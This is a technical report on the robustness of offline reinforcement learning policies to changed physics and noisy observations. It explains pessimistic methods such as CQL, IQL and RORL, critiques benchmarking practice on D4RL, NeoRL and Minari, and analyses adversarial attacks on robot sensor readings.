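# Robustness of offline reinforcement learning policies to changed physics, noisy observations and real hardware

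## Offline reinforcement learning, pessimism and what can change at deployment

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns from numerical rewards how to choose actions in sequence. In its usual, online form, the program learns by acting and observing the results over many trials. In offline reinforcement learning, the program must learn a decision rule (a policy) using only a fixed set of records, such as a robot's logs or patients' treatment histories. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, list health care, dialogue systems and robotics among the fields where learning by trial and error can be too dangerous or too expensive.

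The finished policy then has to work under conditions that may differ from those in the records. Motors wear out, sensors drift, floors get wet, and a simulator never exactly matches the machine it models. A policy is robust to such a change if it still performs well. Most offline methods are also pessimistic: they lower the estimated value of actions that the data supports poorly, or keep the policy away from them. The formulas below show why this pessimism is different from robustness and does not guarantee it.

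### The decision process and the dataset

The standard model is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states $s$, a set of actions $a$, a transition function $P(s'|s,a)$ that gives the probability of each next state, a reward $r(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Its return is the discounted reward it can expect to collect:

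$$J(\pi;P)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The Q-function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on. It obeys a recursive rule, the Bellman equation:

$$Q^\pi(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P,\;a'\sim\pi}\big[Q^\pi(s',a')\big].$$

Q-learning replaces the average over the next action $a'$ with a maximum, which gives the value of the best policy. In practice, a neural network approximates $Q$, and training repeatedly moves its output for each recorded $(s,a)$ toward the target $y=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$.

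In the offline setting, the records form a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of transitions $(s,a,r,s')$. The policy or mixture of policies that produced them is the behavior policy $\pi_\beta$. The environment that produced them, with its original physics and sensors, is the nominal environment, and its transition function is $P_0$. A state or action is out-of-distribution if it is rare or absent in $\mathcal{D}$.

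### Why ordinary Q-learning overestimates

For example, a delivery robot at the foot of a ramp might have a choice of speeds 1, 2 and 3. The log contains only speeds 1 and 2, in equal numbers, with true values of 5 and 6. Speed 3 would tip the robot over, so its true value is −10. A network that fits the two recorded values may well extrapolate linearly and output 7 for speed 3.

Q-learning takes the maximum, so it selects 7. With a discount of 0.9 and no reward on the way to the ramp, the target for the preceding state becomes 6.3, although it would be only 5.4 using the best recorded speed. The error has now spread to a state that the data covers well, and further training spreads it to earlier states. This could happen without the upward slope too. Even if the network's errors on unseen actions were as often too low as too high, the maximum would still tend to pick actions whose values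 were too high.

An offline learner cannot correct its estimate by trying speed 3 and tipping over, as an online learner would. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup named this problem extrapolation error in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018). Levine and colleagues show its effect in an experiment with Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a standard online algorithm, on fixed data from a simulated running robot. The return rose and then fell sharply during training. More data did not generally prevent the fall, so ordinary overfitting was not the cause.

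### The main forms of pessimism

Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), which Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, introduced, adds a penalty to the training of the Q-function. In its common version the network minimizes

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\beta}Q(s,a)\Big]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big].$$

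The logarithm is a soft maximum, so the highest values dominate it. At the ramp, where the estimates for speeds 1, 2 and 3 are 5, 6 and 7, the penalty pushes the value of speed 3 down with a gradient of about 0.67α and pushes the values of speeds 1 and 2 up with gradients of about 0.41α and 0.26α. The squared error keeps the values of the two recorded speeds near their targets. It doesn't constrain speed 3, which was not recorded, so that value keeps falling until it contributes almost nothing to the logarithm.

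Kumar and colleagues prove that, with a large enough $\alpha$, the policy's estimated value is with high probability no higher than its true value in every state of the dataset. The guarantee covers the average over the policy's actions, so single Q-values can still be too high. The true value is also the value under $P_0$, so the proof gives no lower bound once the physics changes. The estimates can also be much too low. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) addresses this problem with targets that span several recorded steps and so stay closer to the behavior policy's own value.

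A simpler approach leaves the Q-function's training alone and restrains the policy. Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, took TD3, an online algorithm with a separate policy network, and added a term for behavior cloning, which is plain imitation of the recorded actions. The policy of the resulting method, TD3+BC, maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\lambda\,Q(s,\pi(s))-(\pi(s)-a)^2\big],\qquad \lambda=\frac{2.5}{\text{mean}\,|Q|}.$$

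Dividing by the average size of $Q$ keeps the balance between reward and imitation similar across tasks. Suppose the ramp robot can choose any speed and the log consists of the two recorded speeds. Imitation alone would give a speed of 1.5. If the Q-function rises by one for each unit of speed, $\lambda$ is about 0.45 and the policy chooses a speed of 1.73. Reaching speed 3 would require a $\lambda$ of 3. Fujimoto and Gu found that this small change matched or beat more complicated methods on most of their tasks and trained in 39 minutes, while CQL took over four hours.

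Implicit Q-Learning (IQL) never evaluates an unrecorded action while it trains. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, fit a second network, $V(s)$, to the Q-values of recorded actions with a lopsided squared error:

$$L_V=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\,|\tau-\mathbf{1}(u<0)|\,u^2\,\big],\qquad u=Q(s,a)-V(s).$$

With $\tau=0.5$ this gives the ordinary average, 5.5 at the ramp. With $\tau=0.9$, values above $V$ weigh nine times as much as values below it, and the result is 5.9. As $\tau$ approaches 1, $V$ approaches 6, the best recorded value. The Q-function then trains toward $r+\gamma V(s')$, so the imaginary 7 never enters. Finally, the policy is trained to imitate the recorded actions, with more weight on those whose Q-value exceeds $V$. Kostrikov and colleagues keep $V$ separate from $Q$ because applying the lopsided error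 directly to the targets would also favor lucky transitions. With a separate $V$, the method favors the better recorded actions but averages over what the environment does next. The best $\tau$ depends on the task and the dataset, and *Post-Hoc Critic Comparison and Adaptive Routing via Split-Point Analysis* (2026) describes choosing it without any trials as a key challenge.

The remaining approach measures epistemic uncertainty, the kind that comes from limited data and that more data would remove. An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, train $N$ Q-networks, an ensemble, and use the lowest estimate. Leaving out a bonus for randomness that SAC includes, the target is

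$$y=r+\gamma\min_{j=1,\dots,N}Q_j(s',a'),\qquad a'\sim\pi(\cdot|s').$$

Networks that agree on the recorded speeds may output 9, 7, 4 and −1 for speed 3, and taking the minimum rules that speed out. If the estimates follow a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected minimum is roughly $m-c_N\sigma$. In the approximation used by An and colleagues, $c_N$ is about 0.6 for two networks, 1.6 for ten and 3.0 for five hundred, so a larger ensemble is more pessimistic. Their method, SAC-N, sometimes needs an ensemble that large, and they used 500 networks on one dataset from a simulated hopping robot. They found that it needs so many because the networks extrapolate in the same direction and so fail to disagree about actions just outside the data. A variant, EDAC, trains the networks to differ and can work with as few as a tenth as many.

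### What can change at deployment

In most offline methods the policy is static after training: it maps the current input to an action and learns nothing more. One step of its deployment looks like this, in a simplified form of the notation that Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib*, use for their library of robust methods:

$$o_t\sim O(\cdot|s_t),\quad a_t\sim\pi(\cdot|o_t),\quad \tilde a_t\sim A(\cdot|s_t,a_t),\quad s_{t+1}\sim P(\cdot|s_t,\tilde a_t).$$

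The policy receives an observation $o_t$ and issues a command $a_t$. The machine executes $\tilde a_t$, and the environment moves to the next state according to the transition dynamics $P$. In the nominal environment, $\tilde a_t=a_t$, $P=P_0$ and, if the sensors report the full state, $o_t=s_t$. At deployment, a change can affect the observation, the executed action or the transition dynamics.

An observation perturbation alters $O$. For example, a faulty tilt sensor reports level ground while the robot is on the ramp, so the policy commands the speed for level ground. An action perturbation alters $A$, as when the policy commands speed 2 but a worn motor delivers 1. A dynamics shift alters $P$, as when rain makes the ramp slippery and the robot skids at the same speed.

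Averaging over the executed action turns an action perturbation into a dynamics shift, with $P'(s'|s,a)=\sum_{\tilde a}A(\tilde a|s,a)P_0(s'|s,\tilde a)$. A weak motor can therefore have much the same effect on transitions as a heavier robot. An observation perturbation leaves the physics unchanged but in effect replaces the policy with a worse one, $\pi'(a|s)=\sum_o\pi(a|o)O(o|s)$. This is one reason a defense against one kind of change may not work against another. A robust Markov decision process covers changes in $P$ and evaluates a policy by its return under the worst transition function in a given uncertainty set.

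Chen and colleagues also consider delays in sensing or acting, changes in the appearance or layout of a scene, and changes in the reward. A changed reward alters a static policy's score but not its behavior.

Even when the environment hasn't changed, a policy can reach unfamiliar states because it acts differently from the behavior policy. Levine and colleagues use a result on imitation to show how the resulting errors compound. Suppose the dataset gives the optimal action for every state in it, and the learned policy errs at a rate $\epsilon$ on such states. Over an episode of $H$ steps, the best possible bound on the expected number of mistakes grows as $H^2\epsilon$, because one mistake can lead to a state where the policy has learned nothing and keeps making mistakes. With new data from the states the learned policy visits, the bound grows only as $H\epsilon$.

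*Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Balanced Replay and Pessimistic Q-Ensemble* (2021) compares the states and actions in a dataset with those that a CQL policy produced after training on it, and finds a clear difference. Fujimoto and Gu ran ten test episodes for each trained policy, in the simulator that the data came from, and looked at the worst. Performance varied little between episodes for policies from online TD3, but a great deal for those from every offline method they tried, including TD3+BC, whose policy is deterministic. They hypothesize that the cause is poor generalization to unobserved states. A fair test of robustness therefore needs results from both the nominal environment and the changed one, since part of the loss under changed conditions may be a weakness that the policy already had.

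"Robust offline reinforcement learning" can also refer to methods that guard against corrupted training data, for instance by giving suspect records less weight. The resulting policies may then run in a normal environment. This report covers the reverse case, in which the training data is sound and the problems arise at deployment.

### Pessimism in training and caution in deployment

All of the pessimistic methods above rank actions at states drawn from the dataset. Suppose the ramp robot was trained with any of them, and it rains. If the sensors cannot detect water, the robot's input matches many in the log, and the policy chooses a speed near 2 because that speed had the highest reward on a dry ramp. A human driver who suspected that the ramp was wet would slow down, but the training objectives have no term for that possibility. Pessimism favors actions that are well documented in the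 log, so if the log came from fast drivers, the pessimistic action will be a fast one.

The policy is even less reliable in unfamiliar states. Kumar and colleagues note that training never queries the Q-function at out-of-distribution states, though the policy may well encounter them at test time. The policy network still outputs an action in those states by extrapolating.

*Dealing with the Unknown* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2021) tries to close this gap with PessORL, which extends CQL with a penalty on the value of unseen states. It identifies those states by the disagreement among several learned models of the dynamics. The penalty discourages the policy from entering unseen states, but whether it helps a policy already in one is much less clear. Lowering the value of every action in a state by the same amount does not change their ranking, and the dataset contains no transition from that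 state to show which action leads back. The paper argues that PessORL helps the agent recover from unseen states as well as avoid them, but any such recovery has to come from generalization.

A policy needs an additional mechanism to slow down, stop or hand over to a backup controller. The system could check the ensemble's disagreement against a threshold while it runs, or use an adaptive policy that takes into account what has happened since deployment began. SAC-N's Q-networks could be used to measure disagreement, but its standard policy does not use them when choosing actions.

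Pessimism may still help. A robot that keeps to speed 1.73 has more margin on a wet ramp than one that has learned to drive at the edge of tipping over. But pessimism may also do harm. *RORL* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2022) argues that conservatism can make a policy less robust to errors in its observations, and finds that CQL's Q-function changes sharply between neighboring states. Which effect is larger depends on how the behavior policy acted and on whether the change enters through $O$, $A$ or $P$. The formulas don't settle this, but an experiment can, by training policies with more and less pessimism on the same data, changing one part of the loop, and comparing how much of its nominal return each policy keeps.

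## D4RL and the practice of testing where the data was collected

In most published work on offline reinforcement learning, researchers train a policy on a public dataset and then test it in the same, unchanged simulator that produced the dataset. *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) made this procedure standard by releasing a shared collection of tasks, datasets and reference scores. *Minari* (Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues, 2026) still describes D4RL as the field's default benchmark.

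### The tasks, the datasets and the score

D4RL covers seven groups of tasks. In the most popular group, three simulated machines learn to run: HalfCheetah, the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged Walker2d. The other groups involve steering a ball through mazes, walking a four-legged robot through the same mazes, using tools with a robot hand, operating a kitchen with a robot arm, smoothing traffic and driving a car from camera images. Each task consists of a dataset, typically of a million steps, and a simulator for testing.

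The datasets for the running tasks differ in the behavior policy that collected them. The "random" data comes from an untrained network. For the "medium" data, Fu and colleagues trained a policy online with SAC, stopped early and recorded a million steps from it. The "medium-replay" data contains all the data SAC collected before reaching that level, which for Hopper is about 200,000 steps. The "expert" data comes from a fully trained policy, and "medium-expert" combines equal amounts of expert and weaker data. The physics is the same throughout, so comparing results across these datasets shows how the quality and variety of the data affect a method.

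Returns differ widely between tasks, so Fu and colleagues rescale them:

$$\text{score}=100\times\frac{\text{return}-\text{random return}}{\text{expert return}-\text{random return}}.$$

For example, behavior cloning on Hopper's medium data had an average return of 923.5. The expert's return was 3,234.3 and a random policy's was about −20, so cloning's normalized score was 29.

A normalized score depends on its two reference points. Younis and colleagues trained new experts for the running tasks, and their Walker2d expert's return is 1.49 times that of D4RL's expert, so a score of 100 on their data represents a higher return. The reference points are also measured in the nominal environment. The expert's return would probably fall on a slippery floor too, so a drop from 80 to 50 doesn't show how much of the loss a better policy could have avoided.

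### Why the same simulator serves as the test

Fu and colleagues presented simulation as a compromise. Tests on a real system are hard to standardize and share. The alternative is off-policy evaluation, which estimates a policy's return from the records alone, but Fu and colleagues judged it too unreliable. They cited a 2017 competition on placing advertisements, where the estimates were so noisy, despite a huge dataset, that the best entries were statistically indistinguishable from the baseline. A simulator measures $J(\pi;P_0)$, the return under the original physics, accurately and easily, and other groups can repeat the measurement.

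There is a good case for testing a policy in the environment where its data was collected. Offline methods can overestimate the value of actions missing from the data even when the physics stays the same. If a tester also changed the floor, a low score could mean that the method had learned badly or that it had learned a good but fragile policy. It is reasonable for a benchmark to measure one problem at a time, and a robustness test needs the score under unchanged conditions as its baseline. D4RL also exposed weaknesses in the methods it tested. On one medium-sized maze for the four-legged robot, CQL scored 61.2 and all the other methods that Fu and colleagues tested scored 0.

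Under this practice, two policies with the same nominal score can perform very differently once something changes. In tests on dry ramps, the delivery robot that drives at speed 2 will rank above the one that keeps to 1.73, even if the faster one skids in the rain. Fu and colleagues acknowledged some of the limits, noting that D4RL does not explore randomness in the environment in depth, and hoped that the field would move on to real systems.

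### Tuning that a real user could not do

Offline methods have settings to tune, such as CQL's $\alpha$ or IQL's $\tau$. Researchers had been tuning such settings by running candidate policies in the simulator and keeping the best. Fu and colleagues warned that this creates false expectations, because a user with only a dataset cannot do it. They proposed tuning on some tasks and reporting results on others, for example tuning on HalfCheetah and testing on Hopper with the same settings.

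Even careful recent studies tune on the test task. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) trained 162,864 policies with ten methods on 114 datasets. For most combinations of method and dataset, they tried about 200 settings and tested each resulting policy for 100 episodes in the environment the data came from, or about 20,000 episodes per combination. A Hopper episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, so tuning one method on one Hopper dataset could take 20 million steps, twenty times as many as a typical D4RL dataset contains. Most of the improvement came within the first 25 to 50 settings, but even 25 settings would require 2,500 episodes on a real machine.

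The tuning was meant to make the comparison fair, and it affected the results. Performance varied more between settings than between random seeds in 92% of the combinations, and IQL overtook BCQ, an older method, only after tuning. The choice of datasets also affected which method came first. When Omi and colleagues drew random benchmarks of 10 to 15 datasets from their 57 continuous-control ones, a different method ranked first than on the full set in 20% to 25% of the draws.

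A milder version of the problem is testing a policy repeatedly during training and reporting its best result. Younis and colleagues do this for their baselines and say that such scores are optimistic.

Many of these settings also affect robustness because they control how pessimistic a method is. A researcher who sees only nominal returns will choose the degree of pessimism that works best under the original physics. A more pessimistic setting might have been worth the lower nominal return if it did better under changed physics, but nominal returns can't show whether it would have.

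### New game levels

In *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Mediratta, You and colleagues (2024) tested the same methods in new environments. They used Procgen, a set of 16 video games with procedurally generated levels. A new level keeps the rules for reward but has a different starting state and different transitions. For each game, they collected a million steps of play on 200 levels from an expert trained on those levels with PPO, an online method. They used 50 more levels to choose settings and tested on 100 others. The six offline methods included CQL, IQL, BCQ and behavior cloning.

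Cloning did best of the six methods on both the training levels and the new ones, but all six did worse than PPO on both. Cloning also won when half of the data came from a version of the expert that performed only half as well, though its advantage might be expected only when all the data comes from an expert.

To check their implementations, Mediratta and colleagues also trained and tested on a single level. With mixed data, the offline reinforcement learning methods matched or beat cloning on most games in this setting, as they usually do. That ranking did not hold when the methods were trained on many levels and tested on new ones.

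On the mixed data, the average drop from training levels to new levels was similar for all methods, so these results don't show that pessimism made the policies fragile. CQL and IQL ended lower mainly because they had already learned less from the 200 training levels. A new level is also a different kind of change from a worn motor or a wet floor, since much of what changes is the layout.

More varied data helped every method tested for this. With the dataset fixed at a million steps, raising the number of training levels from 200 toward 100,000 clearly improved results on new levels. Collecting ten times as much data from the same 200 levels helped only slightly. In a second test, on a simulated shopping site with 500 unseen instructions, cloning again had the best average score and the highest success rate.

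### Unfamiliar states in an unchanged simulator

Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, kept the physics fixed and asked which part of an offline method limits its performance. The usual explanation was the Q-function. They separated training the value function from the step that turns it into a policy, and varied the amount of data for each across eight environments and 15,488 runs.

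The second step often mattered more. IQL normally uses weighted imitation, but the main alternative, which works like TD3+BC, matched or beat weighted imitation in 15 of 16 comparisons. On a walking task with data from exploratory policies, the alternative raised the score from 99 to 191 without changing how values were learned.

Park and colleagues recommend the alternative in all cases. They attribute its success partly to its ability to go somewhat beyond the range of the recorded actions, while weighted imitation keeps the policy within that range. So they are advising less conservatism, based entirely on evidence from unchanged environments. The advice may also hold under changed physics, but these experiments don't test that.

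Their other experiment bears more directly on robustness. On six D4RL tasks, they measured how far the policy's actions were from those of a near-optimal expert in three sets of states: those in the training data, held-out states from the same dataset, and those the policy reached when it ran. They trained policies offline with IQL, then continued training them online. In many of the tasks, the error fell only in the states the policy reached. The error on both sets of recorded states stayed flat and predicted performance less well.

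The offline policies had thus learned about as much as they could about familiar states and failed mostly in unfamiliar ones, even with the original physics and perfect sensors. A D4RL score therefore partly measures robustness to the states that a policy's own mistakes lead to. Changed physics would probably push a policy into such states more often, though Park and colleagues did not test this.

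They suggest collecting broader data and adjusting actions during deployment. Adding noise to the expert that collected the data generally improved the final policy, even though the recorded actions were worse. This agrees with the Procgen result. Adjusting each action in the direction that raises its Q-value improved on plain IQL in many tasks. However, if the floor became slippery after the data was collected, the Q-value estimates would still be based on the old floor.

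Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, question whether the amount of pessimism is what matters, and point out that studies like that of Park and colleagues stay within one environment. In their own experiment, Weltevrede and colleagues used a simulated two-jointed arm that must bring its hand to the center of a circle. The shoulder sat at one of four points on the circle in training and could be anywhere on it in testing. They trained networks to reproduce Q-values they had deliberately lowered. When they lowered the values in the same way at all four points, the policy kept a near-optimal test return of 0.99, even when the reduction was ten times the largest possible return. When the reduction broke the symmetry between the points, the test return fell from 0.73 to 0.23 as the reduction grew.

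In real offline learning, the pattern of pessimism depends on what the data covers. IQL, trained on expert data from a single shoulder position, reached a test return of 0.49. Weltevrede and colleagues added a training term that makes the policy respond the same way to rotated versions of a situation, which raised the return to 0.98. This remedy requires knowing the symmetry in advance, and rotating the arm leaves its physics unchanged. A dry ramp and a wet one differ in their physics, and no equally obvious symmetry relates them.

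### NeoRL and NeoRL-2

Omi and colleagues note that most later papers skip D4RL's traffic and driving tasks and keep the maze and robot tasks. The NeoRL benchmark was designed to bring the data closer to industrial practice. Its datasets are small and come from conservative policies with little random variation, since operators rarely experiment with working equipment.

In *NeoRL-2*, Gao, Tu and colleagues (2025) added difficulties they had met when applying offline methods. Their seven tasks include a 100-meter water pipeline in which actions take effect late, a diabetic patient whose meals and medication act gradually, and a rocket landing in wind that the policy cannot influence. Another task ends the episode with a large penalty if the policy breaks a safety limit. Most datasets have 100,000 training steps, a tenth of D4RL's usual size, and the one for a fusion reactor has 2,000. The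 data usually came from a single deterministic policy of middling performance. In one task, that policy was a PID controller, the standard feedback controller in industry.

Gao and colleagues tested nine methods, including cloning, on the seven tasks. In 32 of the 63 combinations, the trained policy failed to beat the average return in its dataset, and in 44 it failed to beat that average by five points. No method beat the average by five points on more than three tasks, and none beat it on the task with the safety limit. TD3+BC beat the average most often, on six tasks, but by more than five points on only two.

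The type of pessimism made a large difference for the diabetic patient. The behavior policy scored 73.9, cloning 75.1 and TD3+BC 74.2, while CQL scored 11.0 and EDAC 8.1. Gao and colleagues chose the best settings by running the policies in the simulator, so even these scores are favorable. With three seeds per result, the small differences mean little.

NeoRL-2 makes learning harder, but it also tests each policy in the simulator that generated its data. In one task, Hopper runs on floors whose friction varies between 1.5 and 2.5, and the policy receives the friction as an input. The test never includes a floor outside that range or a faulty friction reading. The fusion simulator is a neural network trained on reactor records, so a good score shows only that a policy can control that network. Gao and colleagues say they designed their simulators to reproduce practical difficulties, not to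 copy real systems faithfully.

### The suites in use in 2025 and 2026

Newer suites have changed the tasks and data more than the environments where policies are tested. OGBench, whose 85 datasets are now widely used, tests whether a policy can combine pieces of recorded behavior to reach a goal. *Dual Advantage Fields* (2026) notes that OGBench's manipulation data often contains useful skills without showing a whole task. For ordinary offline learning, *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) describes five goals per environment, with the recorded rewards recalculated for each goal. The goal can therefore differ from what the behavior policy was doing, but the machine and its physics stay the same.

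New methods still rely on these tests. *Flow Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses OGBench and D4RL, and *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (2026) uses D4RL and NeoRL. The older V-D4RL suite is a partial exception. It replaces D4RL's state readings with camera images, and Mediratta and colleagues describe it as a test of robustness.

Minari, the library that Younis and colleagues maintain, makes the practice more exact by storing what a user needs to rebuild each dataset's original environment. It hosts 338 datasets, including a regenerated D4RL. Younis and colleagues treat any unnoticed difference between the data's environment and the test environment as an error, since even a new simulator version can make scores incomparable. This is sound for reproducibility, but a robustness test then has to introduce its changes on purpose. It can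 do so through the second environment that a Minari dataset can carry for evaluation. Younis and colleagues give the example of an environment with a different goal, but it could also have a slippery floor or a weak motor. Chen and colleagues already train offline methods on Minari's data and test them under such changes.

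## RORL and attacks on what the policy observes

False observations are among the easiest changes to add to a standard benchmark, since the simulator itself can run as before. Yang and colleagues used them to test a CQL policy trained on D4RL's medium data for Walker2d. They rescaled every sensor reading by its spread in the dataset, so a shift of 0.1 means a tenth of a standard deviation. At each step, an attacker could move every reading by up to $\epsilon$, which kept the false observation $\hat s$ in a small box around the true state $s$:

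$$B(s,\epsilon)=\{\hat s:\ |\hat s_k-s_k|\le\epsilon\ \text{for every reading } k\}.$$

Within this box, the attacker searched for the observation that changed the policy's action probabilities most. Yang and colleagues measured the change with the Jeffreys divergence $D_J$, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they become more different. They tried 100 values of $\epsilon$ between 0 and 0.15 and reported a significant loss of return even for tiny shifts.

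*DMBP* (Yang and Xu, 2024) reports a similar test on readings that were not rescaled. A CQL policy trained on Walker2d's medium-replay data scored 79.9 with true observations, 69.2 with random noise of up to 0.15 per reading, and 19.7 with shifts within the same limit chosen to change the action most.

To find the cause, Yang and colleagues shifted the states in 2,560 recorded transitions, kept the actions the same, and compared CQL's Q-values with the originals. The differences grew with the shift size $\epsilon$. When they added a smoothing loss to CQL's training, the Q-function varied less between neighboring states and the policy kept more of its return, especially under large shifts.

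The RORL paper uses this test to illustrate its claim that conservatism can impair robustness. But it doesn't compare CQL with a less conservative version of itself, so the test doesn't show that CQL's penalty caused the sharp changes. The smoothed version was also more robust even though it kept that penalty.

### How RORL trains

RORL starts from SAC-N with ten Q-networks and adds three terms to the training, all of which use states from the box around a recorded state. One term smooths the Q-function. For each network $Q_i$, let $\delta=Q_i(\hat s,a)-Q_i(s,a)$ be the change in value when the state moves and the recorded action stays the same. The loss is

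$$\max_{\hat s\in B(s,\epsilon)}\Big[(1-\tau)\max(\delta,0)^2+\tau\min(\delta,0)^2\Big],\qquad \tau=0.2.$$

Suppose the delivery robot's tilt sensor reads 4 degrees and speed 2 has a value of 6. If the network outputs 7 for the same speed at 4.5 degrees, the loss is 0.8. If it outputs 5, the loss is 0.2, because an underestimate does less harm in offline learning. RORL approximates the maximum loss by drawing 10 or 20 random points in the box and using the one with the largest loss. Searching with gradients instead raised the time for a thousand training steps from 30 to 73 seconds and made little difference to the final policy.

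Smoothing alone can spread overestimation at the edge of the data. Suppose the log only covers slopes of up to 10 degrees, where speed 2 has a value of 6. On an 11-degree slope, that speed tips the robot over and has a true value of −10. Training never sees the −10, and smoothing pulls the estimate there toward 6. The asymmetric weights don't prevent this, since an estimate of exactly 6 gives $\delta=0$ and no loss, so the policy doesn't learn to avoid the steeper slope.

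RORL therefore adds a penalty where its networks disagree. It picks a state $\hat s$ in the box, draws an action $\hat a$ from the current policy at that state, and computes $u(\hat s,\hat a)$, the standard deviation of the ten estimates. Each network then trains toward the target

$$Q_i(\hat s,\hat a)-\lambda\,u(\hat s,\hat a).$$

If the estimates for the 11-degree slope have a standard deviation of 3 and $\lambda$ is 1, a network that outputs 6 trains toward 3. The target falls with the estimate, so the estimate keeps falling as long as the networks' outputs differ and the other terms don't prevent it. An earlier method, PBRL, applies this kind of penalty only at recorded states. In most tasks, RORL reduces $\lambda$ during training, for example from 2 to 0.1 on Hopper's medium data, because a penalty that stays too large can make the whole Q-function negative.

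The remaining term smooths the policy. Leaving out SAC's bonus for randomness, the policy maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal D,\,a\sim\pi}\Big[\min_j Q_j(s,a)\Big]-\beta_P\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\max_{\hat s\in B(s,\epsilon)}D_J\big(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|\hat s)\big)\Big].$$

The attacker in the CQL test maximized the same divergence, so this term trains the policy directly against that attack. *Robust off-policy Reinforcement Learning via Soft Constrained Adversary* (2024) describes theoretical support for the term, an earlier proof that a policy's consistency between neighboring observations limits how much an attacker can reduce its return. The paper adds that methods built on this idea were still not robust enough against stronger attacks.

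Yang and colleagues also prove a bound on how far RORL's policy can fall short of the best one when rewards and transitions are linear in known features. The bound is tighter than PBRL's because the perturbed states act somewhat like extra data. However, it applies to the return when the policy receives true observations, so it doesn't cover attacks on them. The proof also assumes that neighboring states have nearly equal values, which is false for the 10-degree and 11-degree slopes.

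### Three attacks and two ways to search

Yang and colleagues tested the trained policies with three attacks. The random attack draws $\hat s$ uniformly from the box. The action-difference attack picks the $\hat s$ that maximizes $D_J$, as in the CQL test. The minimum-Q attack also uses the Q-function, and looks for the false observation that leads to the worst action in the true state:

$$\min_{\hat s\in B(s,\epsilon)}Q\big(s,\pi(\hat s)\big).$$

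On the ramp, this attacker would look for a slightly false tilt reading that makes the policy choose speed 3.

The action-difference and minimum-Q attacks need a search, and Yang and colleagues used two kinds. The simpler one draws 50 random points and keeps the one that works best for the attacker. The other, which they call mixed-order, starts from 20 random points and takes ten gradient steps from each, staying inside the box.

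They raised $\epsilon$ from 0 to 0.3 on the medium datasets for HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Hopper, with ten episodes for each of four seeds. They compared RORL with EDAC and SAC-10, which is SAC-N with ten networks. EDAC also had ten networks. The table gives the normalized score averaged over all values of $\epsilon$.

| Task | Attack | RORL | EDAC | SAC-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | random | 58.6 | 59.2 | 60.1 |
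| | action-difference, gradients | 38.0 | 33.0 | 34.2 |
| | minimum-Q, gradients | 28.2 | 25.0 | 25.7 |
| Walker2d | random | 94.1 | 95.1 | 48.2 |
| | action-difference, gradients | 56.9 | 37.2 | 23.0 |
| | minimum-Q, gradients | 43.3 | 35.9 | 18.5 |
| Hopper | random | 84.8 | 72.2 | 0.8 |
| | action-difference, gradients | 53.9 | 45.5 | 0.9 |
| | minimum-Q, gradients | 34.7 | 23.7 | 1.4 |

### How strong the evidence is

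RORL did better than EDAC under every deliberate attack. On Walker2d, this lead comes from robustness rather than a higher starting score. Under random noise, RORL averaged 94.1 and EDAC 95.1, and neither average changed when Yang and colleagues gave more weight to larger attacks. The noise therefore hardly affected either policy, so both must have started from about the same nominal score.

The paper gives sensor errors as a main reason to want robustness, and of these attacks, random noise most resembles an ordinary sensor error. Under random noise, RORL led only on Hopper and was slightly behind EDAC on the other two tasks.

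The comparison with SAC-10 is much less informative. On Hopper's medium data, SAC-10 scored 0.8 without an attack, so attacks could hardly lower its score. On Walker2d, its score without an attack was 46.7, with a standard deviation of 45.3 between seeds, which suggests that some runs failed completely. Ten networks are too few for SAC-N on these two tasks, but they are enough on HalfCheetah, where RORL averaged 43.6 over all five versions of the attacks and SAC-10 averaged 41.1.

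RORL's good benchmark scores and its robustness also come from different policies. For the standard D4RL benchmark, Yang and colleagues trained RORL with boxes of 0.001 to 0.01, and it averaged 85.7 over 15 datasets, compared with 82.9 in EDAC's published results. For the attack tests, they trained it with larger boxes of 0.01 to 0.07. This seems to have lowered the nominal score on Walker2d by about eight points, since the benchmark policy scored 102.4 and the attack-trained one about 94. They also attacked the benchmark policies, on six datasets but only up to $\epsilon=0.05$, and RORL's scores fell more slowly than those of EDAC and SAC-10 in most cases.

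The largest attack was more than four times as large as any box used in training, so RORL's robustness extended beyond the attack sizes it was trained on. The minimum-Q test probably understates RORL's lead, because the attacker relies on the policy's own Q-function, and a poor Q-function misleads the attacker. *Towards Robust Policy* (2024) describes this as a general weakness of such attacks on offline methods. When Yang and colleagues had the attacker use the same Q-function against both policies, RORL's lead over EDAC under the largest minimum-Q attack on Walker2d grew from 37.3 to 51.2 points.

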